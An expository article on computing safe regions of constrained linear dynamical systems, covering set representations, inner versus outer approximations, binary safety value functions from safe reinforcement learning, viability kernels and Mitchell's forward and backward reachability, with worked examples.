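# Computing safe regions of linear dynamical systems: reachable sets, invariant sets and binary safety value functions

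## Linear systems, constraints and the sets that describe them

A controlled dynamical system has a state, which changes over time, and an input, which a person or a program chooses. In safety analysis, some states are forbidden, and the safe region is the set of states from which a good choice of inputs can avoid them forever. Engineers want to know this region in advance because no controller can stop a system outside it from eventually entering a forbidden state.

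Control theory and reinforcement learning both compute safe regions. Control theory usually starts from a known model and works with whole sets of states. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, estimates a function that labels states and actions as safe or unsafe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) study a function of this kind that takes only the values 0 and 1 in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*. They note that control theory already has standard tools to approximate the corresponding region for linear and some other systems.

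### States, inputs and failure

The state of a car driving toward a wall can be described by two numbers, its position q and its velocity v. The input u is the acceleration, which the engine and brakes limit to, say, |u| ≤ 1 m/s². In continuous time, the position changes at rate v and the velocity at rate u. Stacking q and v into a vector x lets us write this as ẋ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. Any system of this form is linear. The car is a textbook example called the double integrator, because integrating u twice gives the position.

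A digital controller usually picks an input, holds it for T seconds, then picks the next. After one step, the car's position is q + Tv + (T²/2)u and its velocity is v + Tu. This update is again linear and has the form x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x⁺ is the next state and A and B are new matrices. Gleason, Vinod and Oishi (2018) use this discrete-time form, with T = 0.25 and added noise, in *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube*. A discrete-time model covers only the sampling instants. A system could enter and leave a forbidden zone between two of them, so a guarantee for continuous time takes extra work.

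The failure set G contains every state in which the car has reached the wall, at any speed, and the constraint set K is its complement. The safe region is smaller than K, because K includes states in which the car has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle two metres from a wall at 100 km/h. LaValle also works out the boundary of the region of inevitable collision for the double integrator. Full braking from speed v takes v seconds and v²/2 metres, so a car at 2 m/s needs 2 metres and a car at 4 m/s needs 8. A car whose distance from the wall is no more than v²/2 will hit it, so the region's extent from the wall grows with the square of the speed. Roboticists also speak of inevitable collision states, a concept that *Inevitable Collision States* defines for both moving and fixed obstacles.

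For general systems in cluttered surroundings, LaValle sees no practical way to decide accurately whether a state is doomed. The problem is more tractable for linear systems, especially when linear inequalities describe K and the input set U. Even then, it is not always clear from the constraints alone whether a state is doomed. Biel's *Geometric Theory for Constrained Linear Systems* gives an example with two state variables, both limited to the range from −10 to 10. The input acts only on the first variable, and the second follows x₂⁺ = x₁ − 1.5x₂. From the permitted state (5, −10), the second variable becomes 20 at the next step, whatever the controller does.

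An even smaller system will serve as the running example. It has one state variable and one input:

x⁺ = 2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1, and failure when |x| exceeds 3.

Here A = 2, B = 1, U is the interval [−1, 1] and K is the interval [−3, 3]. The system is unstable because, with zero input, any nonzero state doubles at every step. The input can change the next state by at most 1. From x = 1, the input u = −1 gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the controller can repeat this forever. From x = 1.5, the same input, which is the strongest available push toward zero, leads to 2, then 3, then 5, which is outside K. So although 1.5 is well inside K, every input sequence starting there drives the state out of K within three steps.

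In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for picking an input, or "action", in each state. A policy's value function gives the score that the policy will collect from each state onward, and the optimal value function gives the score of the best policy. The Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the value of the next state. Its usual form is V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γV(s′)], where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and γ a discount factor below 1. One can solve it by inserting any guess for V on the right, taking the result as the new guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single solution. The binary equation of Castellano and colleagues has no discount factor and lacks this property.

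### Operations on sets

Set-based methods apply the model to a whole set of states instead of a single state. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, compares this to exhaustive simulation because each step covers every possible input from every state reached so far. The computation requires only a few operations on sets.

The linear image MP of a set P contains the points Mx for all x in P. The Minkowski sum P ⊕ S contains every sum of a point from P and a point from S. If the state of a linear system can be anywhere in X and the input anywhere in U, the possible next states are AX ⊕ BU. In the running example, X = [1, 2] gives [2, 4] ⊕ [−1, 1] = [1, 5]. Intersecting this with K leaves [1, 3], the states that have not failed.

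The Minkowski difference P ⊖ S contains the points y for which y + s lies in P for every s in S. It shrinks P by the shape of S, so [1, 5] ⊖ [−1, 1] = [2, 4]. Adding [−1, 1] to [2, 4] gives [1, 5], so the difference undoes the sum here, as it always does for closed, bounded convex sets. Subtracting first and then adding can lose points. For example, subtracting a disc from a square leaves a smaller square, and adding the disc back gives the original square with rounded corners.

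Which of the two operations applies depends on whether a controller or the wind determines the push s. If a controller chooses s, it can bring y into P exactly when y lies in P ⊕ (−S), where −S is S reflected through the origin. If the wind determines s, y is certain to land in P only when it lies in P ⊖ S. Confusing the two cases gives a region that is too large or too small.

All these operations preserve convexity, meaning that if each input set contains the line segment between any two of its points, so does the output. Unions and complements of convex sets may not be convex. In the running example, K is one interval, while G consists of two separate pieces. Algorithms therefore tend to store convex sets and represent unavoidable unions as lists of convex pieces.

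### How a computer stores a set

Maler writes that a usable representation must be finite and must let a program test whether a given point belongs to the set. It should also be closed under the operations the algorithm needs, meaning that their results have the same format. Finiteness alone is not enough, because the formula "all x that some starting state reaches at some time" is finite, but testing a point against it amounts to solving the original problem.

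The most common choice is the polytope, a bounded set with flat faces. It has two standard descriptions. The half-space form lists linear inequalities, Hx ≤ h. The vertex form lists corner points, and the polytope is their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. One form can be much larger than the other. For example, a box in 100 dimensions has 200 inequalities and 2¹⁰⁰ corners. Converting between the forms takes exponential time in the worst case.

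Each form makes different operations easy. A program can intersect two polytopes in half-space form by joining their lists of inequalities. It should then delete the redundant ones. Biel does this with one linear program per inequality, which maximises the left-hand side subject to all the other inequalities. If the maximum stays within the bound, the inequality is redundant. In vertex form, a program can apply a matrix by multiplying each corner by it. The Minkowski sum is harder to compute, and every step of a linear system with inputs contains one. Tiwary, in *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes*, proved that listing the faces of the sum is NP-hard when both polytopes are given as inequalities, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

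An ellipsoid is the set of x with (x − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1, where c is the centre and the matrix Q determines the shape. Describing it in n dimensions always takes n(n + 3)/2 numbers, so the description does not grow during a computation. A linear image of an ellipsoid is also an ellipsoid, but the sum or intersection of two ellipsoids generally is not, so a program has to approximate it with another ellipsoid.

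A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments. Its points are c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, where each αᵢ ranges from −1 to 1 and the vectors gᵢ are the generators. Applying a matrix to a zonotope multiplies the centre and each generator by that matrix. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes adds their centres and joins their generator lists, which takes little computation, though the list gets longer each time. The intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre and intersection can destroy that symmetry. For example, the square with corners (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1) intersects the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1 in a triangle. The Minkowski difference of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope either. *On Computing the Minkowski Difference of Zonotopes* (2015) contains a three-dimensional counterexample in which each zonotope has four generators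 and some faces of the difference are not symmetric.

Constrained zonotopes fix much of this by adding linear equations that the coefficients αᵢ must satisfy. They can represent every polytope, and according to *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025), computing their Minkowski sum takes polynomial time, while the same operation takes exponential time in both polytope forms. But simple queries, such as how far the set extends in some direction, now require solving a linear program.

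That query has a name of its own. The support function of a convex set P gives, for each direction ℓ, the largest value of ℓ·x over the points x of P. Le Guernic and Girard (2010), in *Reachability analysis of linear systems using support functions*, use it as a representation in its own right, because the operations become arithmetic:

- for a linear image, ρ_MP(ℓ) = ρ_P(Mᵀℓ);
- for a Minkowski sum, ρ_P⊕S(ℓ) = ρ_P(ℓ) + ρ_S(ℓ);
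- for the convex hull of two sets, the larger of the two values.

The support of a zonotope in direction ℓ is ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + … + |ℓ·gₚ|. With centre 0 and generators (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the direction (1,0) gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so no point of this hexagon has a first coordinate above 2. If failure means ℓ·x ≥ b, as with the wall, one such number is enough to check safety, because a set avoids failure exactly when its support in direction ℓ is below b. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) uses this to evaluate only a few directions, which typically requires less computation than finding the full sets.

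Support functions also simplify the Minkowski difference of P and S when P is given by inequalities. One keeps the normal vector of each inequality and lowers its bound by the support of S in that direction (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*). Intersection remains difficult. *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (2020) notes that the support function of an intersection has no closed formula. The smaller of the two sets' supports is an upper bound, but it can exceed the true value.

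The table summarises these properties, largely following the comparison in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021). In the difference column, each row refers to the format of the set being shrunk, unless the entry is marked otherwise.

| Representation | Linear image | Minkowski sum | Minkowski difference | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope, half-spaces | exact; cheap if the matrix is invertible | exact, expensive | exact, cheap | exact, cheap |
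| Polytope, vertices | exact, cheap per vertex | exact, expensive | exact after conversion to half-spaces | exact, expensive |
| Ellipsoid | exact, cheap | approximate | approximate | approximate |
| Zonotope | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | approximate | approximate |
| Constrained zonotope | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | exact after conversion to half-spaces | exact, cheap |
| Support function | exact, cheap | exact, cheap | cheap for the set subtracted from a half-space polytope | cheap upper bound only |

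No row is fast and exact for every operation, and the slow entries matter in practice. Gleason and colleagues computed the states from which a noisy double integrator can stay inside a box for five steps with a probability of at least 0.8. Polytope operations took 0.98 seconds to bound this set from inside and outside. Dynamic programming, which divides the state space into a grid, took 8.16 seconds on a 41 × 41 grid and 59.76 seconds on one twice as fine in each direction. For longer chains of integrators, however, the polytope method worked only up to six dimensions, or four with a more detailed model of the noise. They attribute this limit mainly to the conversion between vertices and half-spaces.

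### Which errors are dangerous

Computing these sets exactly is often infeasible, so most methods approximate them. An inner approximation lies inside the exact set, and an outer approximation contains it. Both can be useful, but what the set represents determines which one is acceptable for a safety claim.

A computed safe region must lie inside the true one. In the running example, a computed region that extends to 1.5 would include a state that is bound to fail. A region that stops at 0.5 is safe but needlessly excludes the state 1, from which the controller could keep the system in K forever. A computed doomed region must instead contain the true one, since any doomed state it misses will be treated as safe. Wetzlinger and Althoff apply the same rule, using outer approximations for the states that cannot avoid an obstacle and inner approximations for the states that a controller must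 be able to steer to a goal. The two requirements are consistent, because removing an outer approximation of the doomed region from K leaves an inner approximation of the safe region.

The error must stay in the same direction through the whole chain of operations, which rules out some otherwise attractive set representations. In the ellipsoid software that Gleason and colleagues reviewed, intersections come out too small and Minkowski sums too large, so a computation that uses both has no guaranteed direction of error. They rejected zonotopes for their inner approximation because the Minkowski sum after an intersection comes out too large, which would void the guarantee. Sampling a support function in finitely many directions also errs outward, because the resulting half-spaces enclose the set. For a convex set, the convex hull of points known to belong to it is an inner approximation.

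The Minkowski difference P ⊖ S shrinks when S is replaced by a larger set. To compute an inner approximation of a safe region, one therefore subtracts an outer approximation of the disturbance set S from an inner approximation of P.

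## The safe region defined by a binary safety value function

In the running example, x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and failure when |x| exceeds 3, the safe region is the interval [−1, 1]. The input u = −x keeps the system at any state in this interval. Outside it, the distance to the interval, |x| − 1, at least doubles at every step whatever the input, so |x| eventually exceeds 3. Castellano and colleagues define this kind of region for general deterministic systems, using a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each state-action pair.

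Their dynamics have the form s′ = F(s, a), where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The states form a continuum, but the controller has only finitely many actions. The running example fits this setting if the controller is limited to the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

### Scoring policies, states and actions

Let i(s) be 1 if s lies in the failure set G and 0 otherwise. A policy π may choose its actions at random, so a single starting state can lead to several trajectories. The safety value of the policy is

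v^π(s) = sup over t ≥ 0 of max i(s_t),

where the maximum runs over all states s_t that have positive probability after t steps. The value is 1 as soon as one possible trajectory touches G, however unlikely that trajectory is. A policy that picks a fatal action once in a million steps gets the same score as a policy that picks it at once.

The function b^π(s,a) is the same score when the first action is a and later actions follow π. Minimising over all policies gives v*(s) and b*(s,a). An action a is safe in state s if b*(s,a) = 0, which means that some policy can still avoid failure forever after a is taken. The safe region S_safe contains the states with at least one safe action, and failure is unavoidable from every other state.

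For the running example with three actions, the values are:

| State x | b*(x, −1) | b*(x, 0) | b*(x, 1) | v*(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doing nothing is safe at 0.5, but at 1 the controller must push toward zero with full force. The function v* has the same value at both states, and only b* shows which actions to avoid.

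*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) measures this difference by the volume of safe actions available in a state. In the running example with the full input interval, this volume is 2 − 2|x|, which falls from 2 at the centre to 0 at the edge. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that rewarding a policy for randomness while forbidding failure steers it toward states with more safe actions. The most likely actions of such a policy also withstand more noise.

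### The binary Bellman equation

The definition of b* refers to infinitely many future times. Castellano and colleagues remove them by splitting off the present. Under a policy π, the system fails from (s, a) if s has already failed or if the trajectory from s′ fails, so b^π(s,a) = max{i(s), v^π(s′)}. Both terms are 0 or 1, and for such numbers max{p, q} equals p + (1 − p)q. This is the logical OR. Choosing the best policy from s′ onward gives

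b*(s,a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min over a′ of b*(s′,a′).

In words, a pair is unsafe if the state has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

The step to the best policy uses the identity v*(s) = min over a of b*(s,a). If v*(s) were 1 but some first action a had b*(s,a) = 0, a policy that takes a in s would score 0, which contradicts the definition of v* as the minimum.

Repeated substitution, which solves the ordinary Bellman equation, is less reliable here. Let Tb be the result of inserting a guess b on the right-hand side. A contraction shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below 1. Since two different binary functions always differ by exactly 1 somewhere, a contraction would have to send all of them to the same function in one step. But T leaves both b* and the constant function b = 1 unchanged, the latter because anything OR 1 is 1, and these two solutions differ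 whenever a safe state exists.

For some first guesses, the iteration never converges. One example is the system x⁺ = −x with no control and K = [−3, 3], where every state in K is safe. If the first guess marks the positive states in K as unsafe and the rest as safe, the next guess marks the negative states as unsafe instead, and the labels keep swapping.

The undiscounted safety operator is not a contraction. A common remedy is to introduce a discount factor, which means solving a slightly different problem. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) still do so for this reason in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Castellano and colleagues instead keep the undiscounted equation and study its solutions.

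### What every solution guarantees

Let b̃ be a solution with at least one value of 0, and let C be the set of states in which some action has b̃ = 0. The theorem of Castellano and colleagues makes these claims about C:

- C is a controlled invariant set and does not meet G;
- no policy can bring the system into C from outside;
- any policy that avoids the actions with b̃ = 1 keeps the system in C.

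The proof of invariance starts with a state s in C and an action a with b̃(s,a) = 0. By the equation, the OR of i(s) and the minimum of b̃(s′,a′) over a′ is 0, so both are 0. This means that s has not failed and s′ is in C. The same reasoning applies at s′ and every later state. It holds for any action with b̃ = 0, so the controller can choose any of them, even at random.

To prove the no-entry property, suppose that a state s outside C has not failed and that some action a leads from s to a state s′ in C. Then i(s) = 0 and the minimum of b̃ at s′ is 0, so b̃(s,a) = 0. Hence s is in C, which is a contradiction.

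It also follows that a subset C of K belongs to a solution exactly when C consists of all states in K from which some action leads into C. This condition is stronger than controlled invariance. In the running example, [−0.5, 0.5] is controlled invariant because u = −x keeps every state in it fixed. But it belongs to no solution, because the input −1 takes 0.7, which is outside the interval, to 0.4, which is inside it.

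The guarantee requires the equation to hold at every state. Suppose a function marks the interval [−1.01, 1.01] as safe in the running example. The equation then requires that from each state in the interval, some action leads back into it. This fails only for states with |x| between 1.005 and 1.01, which a check on sampled states could easily miss. Yet every state with |x| above 1 is doomed, including those with |x| between 1 and 1.005, which pass the check.

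### Maximal does not mean largest

Castellano and colleagues call the regions C maximal, by which they mean that the regions have the no-entry property. They derive from this property that if the system can enter a smaller part of C from the rest of C, that part alone is not the region of any solution. A region that is maximal in this sense can still leave out most of the safe states.

In the system x⁺ = x, with no control, the state never changes, so every state in K is safe. No state can enter any set from outside, so every subset of K passes the test. Different solutions therefore label all of K safe, only its positive half, or only the point 0. The theorem excludes b = 1 as the only spurious solution, but a solution that labels a single point safe is hardly more useful.

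This ambiguity is familiar from undiscounted control problems. Bertsekas (2015), in *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming*, gives an example with two states. In state 1, the controller can stay at cost 0 or move at cost 1 to state 0, where all further costs are 0. The optimal cost of state 1 is 0, because the controller can stay there forever. But any value from 0 to 1 satisfies the Bellman equation for state 1, because the state can lead back to itself at cost 0 and nothing else in the equation rules out the wrong values.

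Control reduces the ambiguity, because a solution must give the same label to states that can reach each other without failing. In the running example with the full input interval, the controller can steer from any state strictly between −1 and 1 to any other, so a solution labels either all of these states safe or all of them unsafe. The endpoints can have a different label. From x = 1 the next state is at least 1, so the system cannot enter (−1, 1), and the equation allows the label "unsafe" for 1. The intervals [−1, 1], (−1, 1), [−1, 1) and (−1, 1] are therefore all safe regions of solutions. The difference between them has no practical importance here.

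It matters more when failure states separate the safe ones. For example, a vehicle on a line with x⁺ = x + u and |u| ≤ 1 fails in a pit at |x| ≤ 1 and also beyond |x| = 5. It cannot jump across the pit, so the safe states on the left, those on the right, and both together each correspond to a solution. A function trained only on data from the right side could satisfy the equation everywhere and still label every state on the left unsafe.

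The proof of the no-entry property covers only states outside the region that have not failed. The property can be violated from a failed state if the model lets a vehicle continue after failure. In the pit example, the vehicle can then drive from 0.5, inside the pit, to 1.5 on the right bank. If episodes end at failure, the property holds for failed states as well.

Every C is controlled invariant and avoids G, so it is an inner approximation of the true safe region. A solution that is too small is acceptable because all the states it contains are still safe.

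### The viability kernel

S_safe is the largest of these regions. Long before safety critics existed, control theorists knew it as the viability kernel of K, a term from viability theory, which studies whether systems can satisfy constraints indefinitely. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) brings this concept into reinforcement learning. A state s belongs to the kernel if at least one evolution of the system from s never fails, which is the condition v*(s) = 0.

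S_safe is also called the maximal controlled invariant set in K, where "maximal" means largest. Since b* solves the binary equation, S_safe is controlled invariant and avoids G. If D is any other controlled invariant set inside K, a controller can keep the system in D forever if it starts there, so the system never fails and D lies in S_safe. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, describe the same identity and add that the complement of S_safe consists of the states from which no input can prevent failure.

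b* is therefore the smallest solution of the binary equation, meaning that it is 0 wherever any other solution is 0. In viability theory, the set of pairs with b*(s,a) = 0 is called the viable set. *A Learnable Safety Measure* notes that projecting this set onto the states gives the kernel.

Papers define the safe region differently, which can change the states it contains. Massiani and colleagues require a trajectory to avoid failure only from the first step onward, so their kernel can contain failed states that return to safety at once, and would include the vehicle at 0.5 in the pit. Castellano and colleagues also require the starting state to be safe, which excludes that state.

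The phrase "safe set" is also ambiguous. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses it for K, the set of states that satisfy the constraints now. Its "feasible set" contains the states from which one particular policy satisfies the constraints forever. This set lies inside S_safe and can be much smaller. In the running example, the policy that always picks u = 0 has the feasible set {0}.

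### Starting from b = 0

The equation has many solutions, but applying T repeatedly finds b* if we start from b = 0, which marks every pair as safe. After k rounds, a pair has the value 1 exactly when every continuation fails within the first k states, counting the present one. Values therefore change only from 0 to 1. In the running example, the states still marked safe after one, two, three and four rounds are those with |x| at most 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25. These bounds approach 1, the bound of the safe region.

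A doomed pair cannot keep the value 0 forever. If it did, then for any number of steps, some action sequence would survive that long, but none would survive indefinitely. These sequences form a tree that branches at each choice of action. Because each choice has finitely many branches, at least one branch must contain surviving sequences of every length. The same reasoning applies at the next state along that branch, and repeating it gives an infinite sequence that never fails, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is doomed.

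Bertsekas states that, in undiscounted problems with nonnegative costs, the optimal cost is the smallest solution of the Bellman equation, and that iteration from zero converges to it if each state has finitely many controls. The binary problem is a special case, with a cost of 1 at the first failure and 0 otherwise. Since T preserves order, iteration also converges to b* from any starting guess between 0 and b*. Lattice theorists call this scheme Kleene iteration, and *Exact Computation of Maximal Invariant Sets for Safe Markov Chains* uses a version with a different starting set to find maximal invariant sets exactly.

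With infinitely many controls, the iteration can converge to the wrong function. In another example from Bertsekas, the state is a number x ≥ 0, and the controller can either stop at a cost of 1 or move to x + u, for any u > 0, at a cost of x. From x = 0 the best choice is to stop, for a total cost of 1, because any move leads to a positive state, from which the total cost is infinite unless the controller eventually stops. But the iteration from zero gives the value min{1, kx} after k rounds, which is 0 at x = 0 for every k, because the controller can keep the total cost over any fixed number of steps arbitrarily small by choosing tiny moves.

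The same failure can affect safe regions. *Infinite Time Reachability* (Bertsekas, 1972) constructs scalar systems in which some states can remain in a set for any finite number of steps but not forever. It also proves that a compactness condition on certain sets of state-control pairs prevents this. Linear systems satisfy the condition if K is closed and bounded and U is closed, so the failure cannot occur in the running example, even with its full input interval.

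The iteration can converge without reaching its limit in finitely many rounds. From x = 1.001, the system can delay failure until the eleventh step, so T needs twelve rounds to flag that state, and states closer to 1 take longer. Stopping early leaves an outer approximation of the safe region, which is dangerous because it includes unsafe states.

When the states are finite in number, the process does end, and a program can even run it without a model. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, studied a predecessor of b* with the values 0 and −∞, which also allows random transitions. Their algorithm starts with 0 everywhere. It repeatedly draws a pair that it has not yet condemned, observes one transition, and condemns the pair if the transition causes damage or leads to a state with no acceptable action left. The expected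 number of samples until it has found every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) · (|S||A|/ρ) · log(|S||A| + 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ρ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. The lag L is the longest wait before an unsafe choice can reveal its damage. With 100 states, 5 actions, deterministic transitions and a lag of 10, the bound is about 34,000 samples. The running example has no finite lag, since failure takes arbitrarily long from states just above 1, so the bound does not carry over to it.

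### A few actions in place of a continuous input

A linear system usually has a continuous range of inputs, which the designer can choose to replace with a finite list of actions. Castellano and colleagues, for example, replace the range of torques in their pendulum experiment with five values. Removing inputs can only remove ways of avoiding failure, so the safe region for the list lies inside the safe region for the full range. A state from which failure is unavoidable with the list may still be safe with the full range.

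How much of the safe region is lost depends on the list of inputs. In the running example, the two inputs −1 and 1 preserve the whole region [−1, 1], but −0.5 and 0.5 preserve only [−0.5, 0.5], so a program that used them would wrongly report that 0.75 is outside the safe region.

Restricting the inputs to a finite set can shrink the safe region even if the set includes the extreme inputs. If the state triples at each step, so that x⁺ = 3x + u, the safe region for the full input interval [−1, 1] is [−0.5, 0.5]. With only the inputs −1 and 1, the system moves from 0 to 1 or −1 and then diverges, so even the centre of that region is unsafe. The remaining safe states form a Cantor set, which has infinitely many gaps and a total length of zero. Adding the input 0 makes all of [−0.5, 0.5] safe again.

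Tabbara and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their method, which divides the state space into cells and bounds a value function that measures how robustly a system can reach a target and avoid failure. The lower bound, which certifies success, is valid for any finite selection of inputs, but the upper bound, which certifies that success is impossible, generally requires the selection to contain every input. If the dynamics change at a limited rate with the input, they propose enlarging the set of possible next states to cover the omitted inputs. For a linear system, the size of the matrix B sets that rate.

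The binary equation also has more solutions when the actions are limited to a finite list. Suppose the actions in the running example are −1, 0 and 1. Doubling a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2 and adding one of these actions gives another such fraction, and doing the same to any other number never does. One solution therefore labels exactly these fractions in [−1, 1] safe, so it labels 1/2 safe and 1/3 unsafe. But 1/3 is safe, because the controller can keep the state alternating between 1/3 and −1/3 forever. This labeling is no longer a solution when the controller can use the full input interval.

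### The claim about linear systems

Castellano and colleagues write that standard tools can approximate the region that b* defines. For nonlinear dynamics, they cite Mitchell and Templeton's toolbox of Hamilton–Jacobi solvers, which they also use to compute the reference regions for their pendulum. They explain that this approach needs the transition function F and the signed distance to G, which is negative inside G. It solves partial differential equations for a function that is zero or positive on S_safe and negative elsewhere. For linear dynamics, they cite *Efficient computation of reachable sets of linear time-invariant systems with inputs* (Girard, Le Guernic and Maler, 2006).

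They do not apply that algorithm or explain how its output relates to b*. Judging by the cited paper's title, the algorithm computes the states that a system can reach, whereas S_safe contains the states from which a system can avoid failure forever. Whether the citation supports the claim depends on what is needed to derive one set from the other.

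## Which reachable set answers the safety question

Engineers use the term "reachable set" for several different sets, including the states a system could get to, the states from which it could get to a target, and the states from which it cannot avoid the target. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, defined eight such sets and proved which of them can establish that a system is safe. The proofs assume only that a starting state and an input signal determine a single trajectory, which is true of every linear system.

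Mitchell's safety problem consists of a system, a set I of initial states and a failure set G. If the input is a disturbance such as wind, the system is safe only if it stays out of G under every possible input, but if a controller chooses the input, each initial state needs only one input that keeps the system out of G.

### Eight sets and the order of their quantifiers

A forward set contains the states that trajectories from I reach, and a backward set contains the states from which trajectories reach G. Either can be a reach set, which is for a single time t, or a reach tube, which covers all times from 0 to t. Either can also be maximal, meaning it contains a state if at least one input signal produces such a trajectory, or minimal, meaning every input signal must do so.

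Let x(s; z, u) be the state at time s if the system starts at z and receives the input signal u. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The eight definitions are then:

| | Reach set at time t | Reach tube up to time t |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal forward: states y with | ∃u ∃z in I: x(t; z, u) = y | ∃u ∃z in I ∃s ≤ t: x(s; z, u) = y |
| Minimal forward: states y with | ∀u ∃z in I: x(t; z, u) = y | ∀u ∃z in I ∃s ≤ t: x(s; z, u) = y |
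| Maximal backward: states z with | ∃u: x(t; z, u) is in G | ∃u ∃s ≤ t: x(s; z, u) is in G |
| Minimal backward: states z with | ∀u: x(t; z, u) is in G | ∀u ∃s ≤ t: x(s; z, u) is in G |

Each choice may depend on the choices to its left. For example, the time s at which the system enters G can depend on the input in the minimal backward tube, whereas the time t in the minimal backward reach set is the same for all inputs.

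The maximal definitions contain only ∃, so the order of the quantifiers makes no difference, and a maximal tube is the union of the reach sets up to time t. A minimal tube contains that union but can be much larger. Mitchell's example is the system ẋ = b − 2 with |b| ≤ 1, which moves left at a speed between 1 and 3. Let G be the interval [−1, 0]. From x = 1 the system must enter G by time 1, because even the slowest run reaches 0 by then. But it is not certain to be inside G at any particular time, because the fastest run leaves G before the slowest one arrives. The minimal backward reach set at time t is [3t − 1, t], which is empty once t exceeds 1/2, so the union over all times is only [−1, 1/2]. The minimal backward tube is [−1, t], which keeps growing with t.

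The minimal backward set and tube are the same if a failed system stays failed. This holds in the running example, x⁺ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and failure when |x| exceeds 3, because any failed state leads to a state with |x| above 5. In other systems, a modeller can get the same effect by freezing the state at the moment of failure.

### When every input must be safe

When nobody controls the inputs, any of the four maximal constructs can be used to decide safety. Mitchell proves that the system is safe up to time t under every input exactly when the maximal forward tube from I does not meet G. An equivalent condition is that the maximal backward tube from G does not meet I. The corresponding reach sets can replace either tube if one checks them at every time up to t. Both directions work because an unsafe trajectory starts in I and ends in G, so a search from either end will find it.

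One of Mitchell's examples is a point in the plane that moves right at speed 1 while the input moves it up or down at a speed of at most 1, so that ẋ = (1, u) with |u| ≤ 1. The point starts in the square [0, 2] × [0, 2], and the unsafe rectangle spans 2 to 4 horizontally and 7 to 8 vertically. The most dangerous trajectory starts at the square's top left corner, (0, 2), and climbs at full speed. When it passes under the rectangle's right edge, it is at height 6, one unit below the rectangle. If the bottom of the rectangle is at height 5 instead, the same trajectory enters it at t = 3, and all four maximal constructs detect this.

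This is a very strict definition of safety for a system with a controller. A parked car facing a wall counts as unsafe, because its driver could accelerate into the wall.

### When one safe input is enough

For a controlled system, only the minimal backward tube always gives the right answer. Mitchell proves that every state in I has an input that keeps it out of G up to time t if and only if the minimal backward tube of G does not meet I. The proof follows from the definition of the tube as the set of states that every input takes into G by time t. A state in the tube therefore has no safe input, while a state outside it has at least one input that keeps the system out of G up to time t.

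The minimal backward reach sets give only a necessary condition. In the system ẋ = b − 2, they never meet the initial set [1, 2], although every state in that set will enter G.

Minimal forward sets and tubes do not show whether a safe input exists. Mitchell demonstrates this with the same point in the plane, which still moves right at speed 1 and can move up or down at speeds up to 1. The obstacle now spans 5 to 7 horizontally and −h to h vertically. The initial set spans 0 to 2 horizontally and −k to k vertically. Both h and k can be 2 or 4.

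We can work out the minimal backward tube by hand. From the state (x₁, x₂), the front of the obstacle is 5 − x₁ away, so the point can move up or down by up to 5 − x₁ before it gets there. It can get past if |x₂| + 5 − x₁ is greater than h. The tube therefore consists of the obstacle and a triangle in front of it, whose tip is at x₁ = 5 − h. For the low obstacle the tip is at 3, and the initial set ends at 2, so every initial state can avoid the obstacle. For the high obstacle the tip is at 1, inside the initial set, so some initial states cannot avoid it. From (2, 0), for example, the point can climb only to height 3 before it reaches an obstacle of height 4.

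The minimal forward tube looks like a mirror image. It consists of the initial set and a triangle to its right, with its tip at x₁ = 2 + k. For the low initial set the tip is at 4, which is short of the obstacle, and for the high initial set it is at 6, inside the obstacle. The four combinations come out as follows:

| Initial set, k | Obstacle, h | Can every initial state avoid the obstacle? | Does the minimal backward tube meet the initial set? | Does the minimal forward tube meet the obstacle? |
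|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 4 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | 4 | no | yes | yes |

The forward tube gives a false alarm in one of the two middle rows and misses a real danger in the other. In this example its answer depends only on the height of the initial set, which is irrelevant, when it should depend on the height of the obstacle.

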